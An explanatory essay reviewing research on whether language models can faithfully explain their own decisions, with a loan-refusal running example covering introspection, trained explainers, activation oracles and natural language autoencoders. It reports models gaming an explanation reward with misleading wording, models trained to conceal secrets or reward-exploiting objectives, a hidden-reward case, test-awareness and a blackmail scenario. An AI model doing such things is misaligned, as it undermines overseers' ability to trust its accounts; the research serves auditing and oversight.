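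If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues could test this because some of their models differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The more similar two models were, the more closely one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but comparing a model with itself showed no extra advantage. A model's answers and probabilities also agreed only weakly with each other, although both usually picked the right sentence. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave no evidence of introspection either.

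Song and colleagues object that Binder's models were very different from each other, so GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because of that difference rather than because Llama can introspect. Finding the advantage in both directions does not answer this objection, since two unlike models would each have trouble predicting the other. But Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models could hardly do it before training. To settle this, researchers would have to train a model to explain itself and train closely related models to explain it too.

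### Explanations with known answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, carried out a comparison of this kind. They distinguish a *target model*, whose workings need explaining, from an *explainer model*, which learns to describe them. The explainer can start as a copy of the target. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Ask a question about the target and find the answer by an experiment on the target.
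2. Fine-tune the explainer on many such questions and answers.
3. Test the explainer on questions that it did not see in training.

In symbols, the fine-tuning looks for the explainer with the lowest average value of

−log p(answer from the experiment | question)

where p is the probability the explainer gives to that answer. The value falls as the probability rises.

The researchers used three kinds of question. One kind is about what a part of the target's internal state stands for. A language model represents its state at each point in its computation as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers can break activations down into recurring patterns, called *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" probably stands for city names. Li and colleagues took features of Llama-3.1-8B, with their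 descriptions, from a public database. They inserted each feature into the explainer's prompt where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to write the feature's description.

Another kind of question is about the effect of changing the target's internal state. Given "Paris is the capital of", the target continues with "France". The researchers ran it again with part of its internal state replaced by the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The answer either stayed the same or changed, for instance to "Italy", depending on which part they replaced. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. Deliberately changing something to see how it affects the output is called an *intervention*.

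The last kind concerns which words of the input affected the target's answer. The target received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict how the target would answer without the hint. This is closest to the refused applicant's question of whether the decision would have been different without the missed payment.

### Close relatives explain the model equally well

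To score the feature descriptions, Li and colleagues had another language model rate how closely each one matched the description in the database. The table shows the average scores for 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B that the explainers had not seen in training, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
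| Llama-3-8B, the preceding version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative, after matching its activations to the target's | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B without this matching | 63.9 |
| Description copied from the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

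The trained model scored almost twice as high as the untrained one. It also scored much higher than a method that only looks up the nearest known feature, so it had learned to do more than repeat its training data.

The scores do not show that a model explains itself best. The two models most closely related to the target scored about as well as the target itself, and the small differences between the three could be due to chance. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored much higher than Gemma-2-9B itself (57.1 versus 43.5).

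Li and colleagues define privileged access as a model's ability to explain itself more accurately than other models can after the same training. The feature scores are evidence against privileged access if "other models" includes close relatives. The scores fit another of Li and colleagues' ideas, that an explainer does well if its activations resemble the target's. The experiment with Llama-3.1-70B supports this idea, because the model's score rose by ten points when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Song and colleagues had also found that the similarity between two models predicted how well one's answers matched the other's probabilities.

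An explainer also needs fewer training examples when it is similar to the model it explains. With less than one percent of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, reached only 35 percent of its own. On a separate measure of how well they described whole activations rather than single features, Qwen scored less than half as high as Llama. Other methods, known as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, are designed to describe whole activations in words.

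An auditor may therefore not have to rely on the lender's model to describe itself. She could train a closely related model that the lender does not control to describe it, provided she can get one and has access to the activations of the lender's model. For most commercial models, she would need the developer's help with both.

### Predicting the effect of a change

On the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage for self-explanation. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers predicted the exact outcome this often:

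| Explainer | After an internal change | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that the hint had made a difference in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the true share was about half. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which models seldom acknowledged hints.

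However, these two experiments compared only unrelated models, so a close relative of Qwen3-8B might have done equally well. The experiment with internal changes is also limited evidence that the model can read activations, because Qwen3-8B still predicted 59.9 percent of the outcomes when trained without seeing the replacement activation. It got most of its information from the text of the question or from its similarity to the model answering the question.

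The result for hints is hard to reconcile with Binder's finding that Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give way to pressure. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of pressure, and either difference could explain the conflict.

The explainer is no longer the model that made the decision. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target and left the target unchanged. The lender could keep using its original model for decisions and have the trained copy explain them. But to learn whether one missed payment mattered, staff would do better to remove it from the application and run the original model again, which gives the true answer instead of a prediction.

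### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its decision

The refused applicant needs an explanation that names the right factors without anyone having to ask about each one. Cheah and colleagues trained models to write such explanations by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several answers, receives a reward for the good ones and becomes more likely to write similar answers. Their method works like this:

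1. Give the model a question with and without an added factor, and record whether its decision changes.
2. Put the question with the added factor, and the model's decision on it, into a new conversation, and have the model write 16 explanations.
3. Give an explanation 1 point if it mentions a factor that changed the decision, or leaves out a factor that did not. Otherwise give it 0 points.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

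In a loan decision, for example, the model would earn a point for mentioning a missed payment that turned an approval into a refusal, and another for leaving out a sentence about religion that did not affect the decision. The researchers made sure that half of the added factors changed the decision. A model that mentions every added factor, or none of them, therefore gets only half of the points.

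The added factors were of two kinds. Some were single words inserted into a sentence, such as "smilingly". Others were opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The researchers trained separate copies of two models on each kind, using questions about everyday situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. They then measured Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it, on new questions from the same tasks and on two tasks the models had not seen in training:

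| Model and added factor | Same tasks, before training | Same tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, single words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The best result on the same tasks is 0.664. If the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it correctly mentions or omits about 83 factors out of 100. In the lender's earlier test, where 50 of 200 edits changed the decision, a model this accurate would mention about 42 of those 50 factors and 25 of the other 150. About 62 percent of the factors it mentioned would be ones that changed the decision, compared with 50 percent for the lender's untrained model. Among the factors it left out, the share would be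 6 percent instead of 14 percent. The explanations would be better, but a lawyer still could not rely on any one of them without checking it.

Cheah and colleagues say the improvement carries over to unseen tasks and cite a figure of 0.691, but that figure comes from one of four combinations. Llama improved moderately with opinions, and both models stayed close to zero with single words. A lender should expect results nearer the lower figures until it has tested its own model, because its tasks and factors would differ from those in training.

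Training on either kind of factor helped very little with the other, so a model that learns to mention a teacher's opinion doesn't automatically learn to mention an applicant's religion. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for Llama, which they say was trained on single words and tested on opinions. Their results table gives that score for training on opinions and testing on single words, and only 0.057 for the direction they describe.

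### Detecting an influence without stating it

The researchers also tried supervised training, which is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. They asked the models whether an added factor would change their decision, and trained them to reply "Yes" or "No" according to whether it had. In the results table, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for single words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. On unseen tasks it stayed below 0.14. The paper's text gives different figures, especially for Llama, which makes these numbers less certain.

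When the researchers then asked these models to explain their decisions, the models did not mention the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic answers, such as that the word had not affected the decision. A likely reason is that the training examples covered only questions about one named factor, and answering those is a different task from choosing which factors to include in an explanation.

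Reinforcement learning trained the explanations directly, which is probably why it worked better. It also slightly improved the models' yes-or-no replies. A reviewer can ask a model directly about a particular factor, but an untrained model's answers are unlikely to help much, as Qwen3-8B's score of −0.049 for opinions shows.

### Attempts to game the reward

A model under training may find a way to earn rewards without doing what its developers want. Cheah and colleagues looked for two such shortcuts. The first was copying large parts of the question into the explanation, which could include the added factor by chance. They found no significant increase in copying when the models correctly mentioned a factor. The second was writing less, to reduce the risk of mentioning a factor that had made no difference. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the factor out, and the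 researchers warn that shorter explanations may omit context people need to supervise the model.

They did not test for a third shortcut, which one of their examples illustrates. Qwen3-8B had to judge whether a description of a cyclist riding down a road implies that he is fixing his bike. Without a hint, it answered no. When the user added that a colleague had chosen C, "maybe", it switched to that answer. Before training, its explanation did not mention the colleague. After training, the model wrote a similar explanation and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct."

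This earned the full reward because the software only searched for the word "colleague" or a similar phrase. But the sentence implies that the model had checked the colleague's answer and found it right, when the colleague's answer had changed the model's. In a loan explanation, "The branch manager's assessment is correct" would likewise conceal that the assessment had decided the case. To prevent this, developers could reward an explanation only if it gives the factor as a reason for the decision, which requires a judge that reads the whole sentence.

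Some of the improvement may also come from changes in the models' decisions. The researchers recorded which factors influenced those decisions before training and did not update the records as the models changed. They acknowledge that the trained models' decisions may have shifted to match the old records more closely, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. They did not measure this shift, or whether the models became worse at the tasks.

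### From one style of explanation to another

A lender may want the same model to list important factors for its lawyer and to write counterfactuals for applicants. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) examined whether training a model in one style of explanation improves its explanations in other styles. They used two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and three tasks: judging whether a short post is positive or negative, deciding how two sentences are related, and sorting news by topic.

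They first measured the influence of each word w in a text x on the model's answer y:

influence of w = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

This is how far the probability of the answer falls when someone blanks out the word. From the most influential word, they built training examples in three styles. If the model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative because of "hate", it could learn to give one of these explanations:

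- the important word, "hate" (attribution);
- the sentence with "hate" blanked out (redaction);
- a sentence that should get the opposite answer, "I love waking up early" (counterfactual).

An explanation counted as faithful if the model's answer changed when the researchers removed the named word or gave the model the edited sentence. Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on short posts, the share rose from 14 to 26 percent for attribution, from 11 to 20 percent for redaction and from 30 to 60 percent for counterfactuals. Training the models only to answer the tasks correctly brought little or no improvement.

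The benefits also carried over between styles. A model that had learned only to name important words became better at blanking them out and at writing counterfactuals. This is encouraging for the lender, because the model seems to have learned something about which words affect its answers, not just a format. Improvements carried over to new tasks less reliably, and mainly for attribution. For example, after training on short posts, the larger model's share of faithful attributions rose by 7 percentage points for sentence pairs and 4 points for news.

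The shares remain low partly because the method allows only one word to change. If a post contains both "hate" and "terrible", removing just one may leave the answer negative. Even the training examples that Doi and colleagues built passed the researchers' own test less than half the time, which is why they call the examples "pseudo-faithful".

### Errors in the training answers

The reliability of a trained model's explanations depends on the method that supplies its training answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest score and judged that only about 27 were clear mistakes by the trained explainer. In roughly 43 cases, the description in the database was vague or wrong. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but the database described it as being about technical and computational terms. The explainer correctly described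 it as marking comparisons and contrasts. A model can sometimes do better than its training answers, but it will probably learn any consistent error in them.

The reward that Cheah and colleagues used would cause a more serious problem with loans. No single change reverses the refusal of the applicant with all three marks, so a model that made decisions the way the original formula did would earn its reward by mentioning none of the marks. Developers would have to test combinations of factors or base the reward on changes in the probability of a refusal.

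Real applications also contain factors that nobody added on purpose. Cheah and colleagues added one word or opinion at a time, so their software could search for it in the explanation. An applicant's job history, schooling and writing style may together suggest her age. Removing this information would take more than one edit, and searching the explanation for a single word wouldn't show whether the model had mentioned it.

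Finally, the models that Li, Cheah and Doi trained to give more faithful explanations were small, with at most 13 billion parameters apart from one larger explainer. Today's most capable models might learn such explanations more easily, or find subtler ways to earn the reward. Li and colleagues advise that when the stakes are high, people should always check a model's account of itself against more rigorous methods, such as experiments that change its inputs.

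## Translating a model's internal state into plain language

To check a model's account of the steps it took, researchers have to read its activations, because experiments that change its inputs cannot test that account. Activations are lists that can contain thousands of numbers, and a lawyer could not use them in that form.

Researchers have trained language models to turn activations into sentences. An *activation oracle* answers questions about another model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without being asked a question, and a second model is trained to rebuild the activation from the description.

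Suppose an auditor uses one of these methods on the language model that refused the loan and gets this sentence:

> The applicant is probably an older woman, and the model is moving towards a refusal because of her age.

The application gives the year the applicant left school but not her age. If the sentence is true, the lender may have discriminated unlawfully. Before relying on the sentence, the applicant's lawyer needs to know how the method produced it and what evidence supports each half.

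### Activation oracles

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used this procedure:

1. Run the target on a text and record its activations.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", with one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Early in the oracle's computation, add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
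4. Let the oracle write its answer.

At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h becomes

h + |h| × v / |v|

where v is the activation from the target and the vertical bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. The formula scales v to the same size as h, so the oracle can take activations from different sources without further adjustment.

Like the explainer models in the previous section, the oracles learned from examples with known answers, about a million in all. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

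Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. One group of models had learned to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracles identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. Other models followed coded instructions and concealed them. The oracles were right about these 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent. The oracles had never trained on activations from models that conceal information, so what they had learned carried over to a new task.

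Although 21 percent is a large improvement for researchers, lawyers need to know that it means nearly four out of five answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess incorrectly and, because they were not trained to express uncertainty, frequently answer even when their confidence is low.

### Answers that may not come from the activations

An oracle can also be right without having learned anything from the target's internal state. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Arya Jakkli and colleagues describe one way this happens, *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers text near the recorded activation. Oracles are good at this because about 600,000 of the training examples asked for nearby words. If an oracle answers that the lender's model is concerned about a missed payment, it may only have recovered the words "missed payment" from the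 application, which anyone could have read.

The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may get the answer from its training or a guess rather than from the activations. When the researchers studied Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics, the oracle's answers were at least as good when it received no activations.

They therefore designed tests in which nearby text would not help the oracle. In one, the target worked on problems such as finding the size of a swimming pool, either with all the necessary measurements or with some missing. At 54 points, they put the same neutral words in the target's reasoning in both versions, so that only the earlier context differed. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. In another test, they asked the oracle which number the target was about to give as the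 answer to a sum. It kept replying 10 or 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

Of the oracle's answers to 77 sets of activations, 49.4 percent were generic and too vague to be wrong. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematical problem. Specific answers could be badly wrong. When the target was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the number of fish caught on the first day was missing.

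The oracles picked up some real information. Choosing among four reasons why the target was changing its approach, they were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model given only the text, but the test had only 15 questions. They also detected slight artificial changes to the target's activations before the changes showed in its writing.

Jakkli and colleagues accept that they may have used the oracles for the wrong tasks, and expect better training to help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) has since reported modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false statements. A lawyer who receives an oracle's answer should ask whether the oracle gives the same answer without the activations. If it does, the answer is not evidence about the model's internal state.

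### Oracles that fail to report a secret

One might expect an oracle to get better at reading a suspicious model by training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of one model to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. For copies that gave hints freely and had trained only on the guessing game, the oracles named the hidden word this often:

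| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from an oracle's activations far more often than by chance, so the oracles had not lost the information. The failure arose later, as the oracle turned its internal state into an answer. When the researchers undid the oracle's training in some of its middle layers, it became more likely to name the word. The failure was also specific to the word the oracle had been trained on. Given a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

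The experiment used artificial secrets and a single underlying model, and the differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about their word. It still shows that a factor can be present even when an oracle doesn't report it. If the lender's model had learned to use age without mentioning it, an oracle that an auditor trained on that model could miss age in particular.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

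Oracles need training examples with known answers, which limits them to facts that researchers can establish in some other way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this need by using the activation itself as the correct answer. The method uses two copies of the target. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in words, and the *reconstructor* attempts to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction succeeds, the description must have contained information about the activation.

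Untrained copies cannot do this, and the verbalizer begins by writing nonsense. The researchers therefore start with ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of texts, a stage they call the warm start. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes the summaries. Its instructions tell it to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ends. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Both then go through this loop many times:

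1. Run the target on a text and record an activation.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation.
4. Measure how far each rebuilt activation is from the original.
5. Adjust the verbalizer so that it becomes more likely to write descriptions that led to a close match, and adjust the reconstructor so that its results move closer to the original.

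The training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of |h − r(z)|²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description and r(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. To get the squared distance, one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up.

The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − m|²)

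Here m is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, the average was 0.2 and 0.6, and the reconstructor returned 0.5 and 0.6. Its squared error would be 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while returning the average would give 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If these errors were typical, the score would be 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75.

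After the warm start, the score was around 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's models. The formula compares lists of numbers and does not measure whether statements are true, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of the statements in the descriptions are true.

The loss doesn't require readable English either. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The researchers now penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial style. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it was apparently using the ordinary meaning of the words.

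The method needs about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe each activation, so describing every step of a long text takes an impractical amount of computation. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer of the target model.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

A description could match an activation but be unrelated to what the model does next. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit repeatedly.

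The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor built one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and the researchers added the difference (edited minus original) to the target's real activation at the line break. In about half of the attempts, the model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" as they intended, ending one line with "like a ferocious mouse".

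This check doesn't depend on the rebuilding score, because its evidence is the target's own output. But it succeeded only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd. When the researchers replaced the whole activation instead of adding the difference, the rhyme did not change. Adding a "mouse" direction might also just make a model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

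A further experiment addresses that last doubt. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, although the edit did not name any number to give. The researchers warn that this behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

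### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to people who had written only in English. In one case, plain-language descriptions of the model's internal state referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five conversations, each involving a different foreign language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

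This suggested that the model was looking for signs of a user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found some.

A lawyer would find this check easier to follow than the one with the rhyme, because she could read the faulty examples herself. Retraining the model without them would have tested more directly whether they caused the behaviour. Still, the descriptions led the researchers to a specific fault that anyone with access to the data could confirm. It would have been hard to think of the right question to ask an oracle.

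### Tests with planted secrets

Researchers can judge these descriptions best when they already know what a model is concealing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. They assigned an AI agent to find the cause of the model's odd behavior. With an autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, that the agent succeeded in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, though this was four to five times the rate for other methods. When autoencoders read a later layer, their descriptions included some of the odd habits but not the supposed scoring flaws behind them.

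In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic's team had released for four open models. They subtracted each original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version and had the autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that were hiding one. An auditor could use the same approach if the lender had fine-tuned an open model. But the autoencoders were worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had learned to give harmful advice.

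### Confabulated details

The descriptions often contain confabulation, fluent but false statements made without any sign of doubt. In one example, the target was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the autoencoder named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which further training did not reduce.

The team looked for ways to tell true statements in the descriptions from false ones. Statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words were more often true than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement made the rebuilt activation worse, on average, than deleting a false one did, but the effect varied too much to identify individual errors. The team therefore reads the descriptions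 for recurring themes and confirms its findings by other methods.

A lawyer needs similar caution, because a description read by itself can look like an admission. In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. At the word where it gave this answer, the descriptions referred to deception. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, because no such references appeared earlier. A separate method for tracing computations showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied more on its own result.

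The confabulation study covered only statements about the text the target model was reading, which anyone can check, so it gives no error rate for statements about what the model was doing with that text. The style of such statements may also come partly from the warm start, for which the researchers admit that their instructions to Claude are "deliberately" leading.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

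Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be false about what the activation does.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two parts, which says that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the rebuilt activation. Because the method rewards closeness to the original activation, a description containing a false claim can score as well as a true one. Šekrst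 and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out without establishing what he did on the night in question.

Researchers can test what a model's internal state does by changing it and seeing how the output changes. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They suppressed the part of its internal activity that seemed to stand for Texas and put in the part for California. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the researchers had misunderstood what those parts did, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

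In the auditor's sentence about the loan, the words "The applicant is probably an older woman" could help the reconstructor recover the activation. The claim that the model is refusing her because of her age might not raise the score, or might raise it only because "refusal" and "age" are related to the right subject. Even a perfect score would not show whether her age affected the decision.

Editing the description in the rhyme experiment changed what the model wrote, which could count against this argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence there came from the changed output, not the rebuilding score. True statements also affected the reconstructor more than false ones, but Šekrst and Geld point out that false statements on a related subject affected it more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if it responds to closeness. Both replies are convincing and consistent with the practice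 of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, never treat a good score as proof.

The two groups differ more over cases where no decisive check exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use autoencoders to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, even if its output does not mention this. Because they cannot observe what the model believes, they made tests more realistic, compared tests with ordinary use and altered the model's internal state. The descriptions then mentioned testing more or less often, as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They argue, however, that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would have behaved in the same way, so calling it a belief goes beyond the evidence. They also point out that the advice to verify descriptions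 by other means fails in the cases where people most want the tool, such as a model with a hidden objective.

They also worry about readers who never see these qualifications. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". A regulator who takes this literally may treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. We accept a witness's account partly because people are generally reliable about such things and because we can examine the witness's record, but the verbalizer has no such record. Its text resembles a first-person report, but another model generated it from a single activation. As with a chain of thought, the fluent wording makes it easy to forget that nobody has checked the account.

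Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions before anyone treats such a description as an explanation:

- **Independence:** someone tests a sample of the claims by changing the model's internal state, in a way that could prove the claims wrong.
- **Reference:** the report lists claims that identify a state separately from claims about what the state does, so that readers can see which ones the score supports.
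- **Stakes:** the more harm a wrong explanation could do, the more evidence it needs. The report also gives the error rate for claims that anyone can check, as a minimum for those that nobody can.

These conditions would add work, but part of it is easy once the autoencoder exists. Engineers can edit a claim and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score never supported the claim. If it changes, they can add the difference to the target's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the target behaves as the claim predicts.

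### What a lawyer may infer

The applicant's lawyer may treat the auditor's sentence as a reason to investigate. The sentence does not show that the applicant's age changed the result, or that the model holds a belief about her or intends to treat her badly. In research on internal states, *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) similarly treats a concept as a candidate until an intervention changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

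The lawyer should first ask the lender to rerun the decision with a different school-leaving year, which is a clue to the applicant's age. The lender should keep everything else the same and run both versions several times. This test needs no access to activations, does not depend on the model that wrote the sentence, and can prove the sentence wrong. If the model rejects the version with the earlier year more often, the lawyer has evidence that the clue counted against her client and no longer needs the sentence. If nothing changes, the rest of the application may be hiding the effect, so the lawyer should also ask for tests on borderline applications.

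| In the auditor's report | What the lawyer may infer before any check | Check to demand first |
|---|---|---|
| "The application mentions a missed payment." | Nothing beyond what the file shows | Read the file |
| "The applicant is probably an older woman." | The activation may contain information about age, especially if many descriptions mention it | Change the clues to her age and see whether the descriptions change |
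| "The model is moving towards a refusal because of her age." | There is a reason to investigate | Change the clues to her age and rerun the decision |
| No mention of age | Nothing | Change the clues to her age and rerun the decision |

If the dispute is about the steps the model took, the lawyer also needs evidence from changing the model's internal state. Engineers could change "older" to "younger" in the description, add the resulting difference to the activation, and compare the number of refusals with the number after random changes of the same size. A clear gap between the two numbers would show that this state can affect the decision, but not that "age" is the best name for it.

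The same limits apply to the lender's lawyer, who cannot defend a refusal by producing hundreds of descriptions that never mention age, because descriptions can leave things out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a model would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, yet descriptions of its internal state at words right beside that remark did not mention this possibility.

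## Writing the explanation and checking that readers can use it

By now the lender's staff know how much each mark counted, which changes would have reversed the refusal, and how the score changed when they reran the application. They still have to explain this in a letter the applicant can understand, and keep a record that supports every sentence in it. They also have to find out whether readers understand the decision, which is harder than asking whether they liked the letter.

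### A sentence about a loan, before and after

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines give an example of a bad explanation for a loan refusal, which PPC Land reproduces. It begins "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and continues "Therefore, you have been rejected for applying for this loan". Only someone who has seen the lender's data can know what the label means. In the version the authority prefers, the lender tells the applicant that it has rejected her application and that the amount she asked for affected the decision most.

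This is much better, because she knows what a loan amount is. But she has to assume she asked for too much, and she doesn't know how much less would have been acceptable. If the invented lender copied the pattern and named only the missed payment, the applicant could again conclude that the lender had refused her for that alone. The authority also cites a study that found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person it affects.

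### "May", "could" and "possibly"

The Dutch authority advises organisations to avoid these words, and bases this advice on a ruling against X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and privacy expert, reposted a news item about criticism of EU plans to tackle child sexual abuse material. Soon afterwards, other users could no longer see his account, according to NL Times' *Court rules X must give privacy researcher access to personal data*. He wrote to X several times to ask why.

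DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* quotes the reply Mekić got from X a month later. X wrote that it had automated mechanisms to analyse posts "which may be associated with" child sexual exploitation, and that it "subsequently may restrict" their reach. Mekić could not tell from this whether X had restricted his account. X's lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024, after he had gone to court.

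Mekić had also asked for his personal data under the GDPR and found X's answer inadequate. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, decided that dispute on 4 July 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the order as ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2024:4019. According to PPC Land, the court found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" insufficiently clear. Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the automated decision and information about its "reputation scores", its labels and Guano, a system that tracks actions taken on an account. X had one month to comply and would then owe €4,000 for each day of delay. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since ruled that Mekić is entitled to see the data X holds on him.

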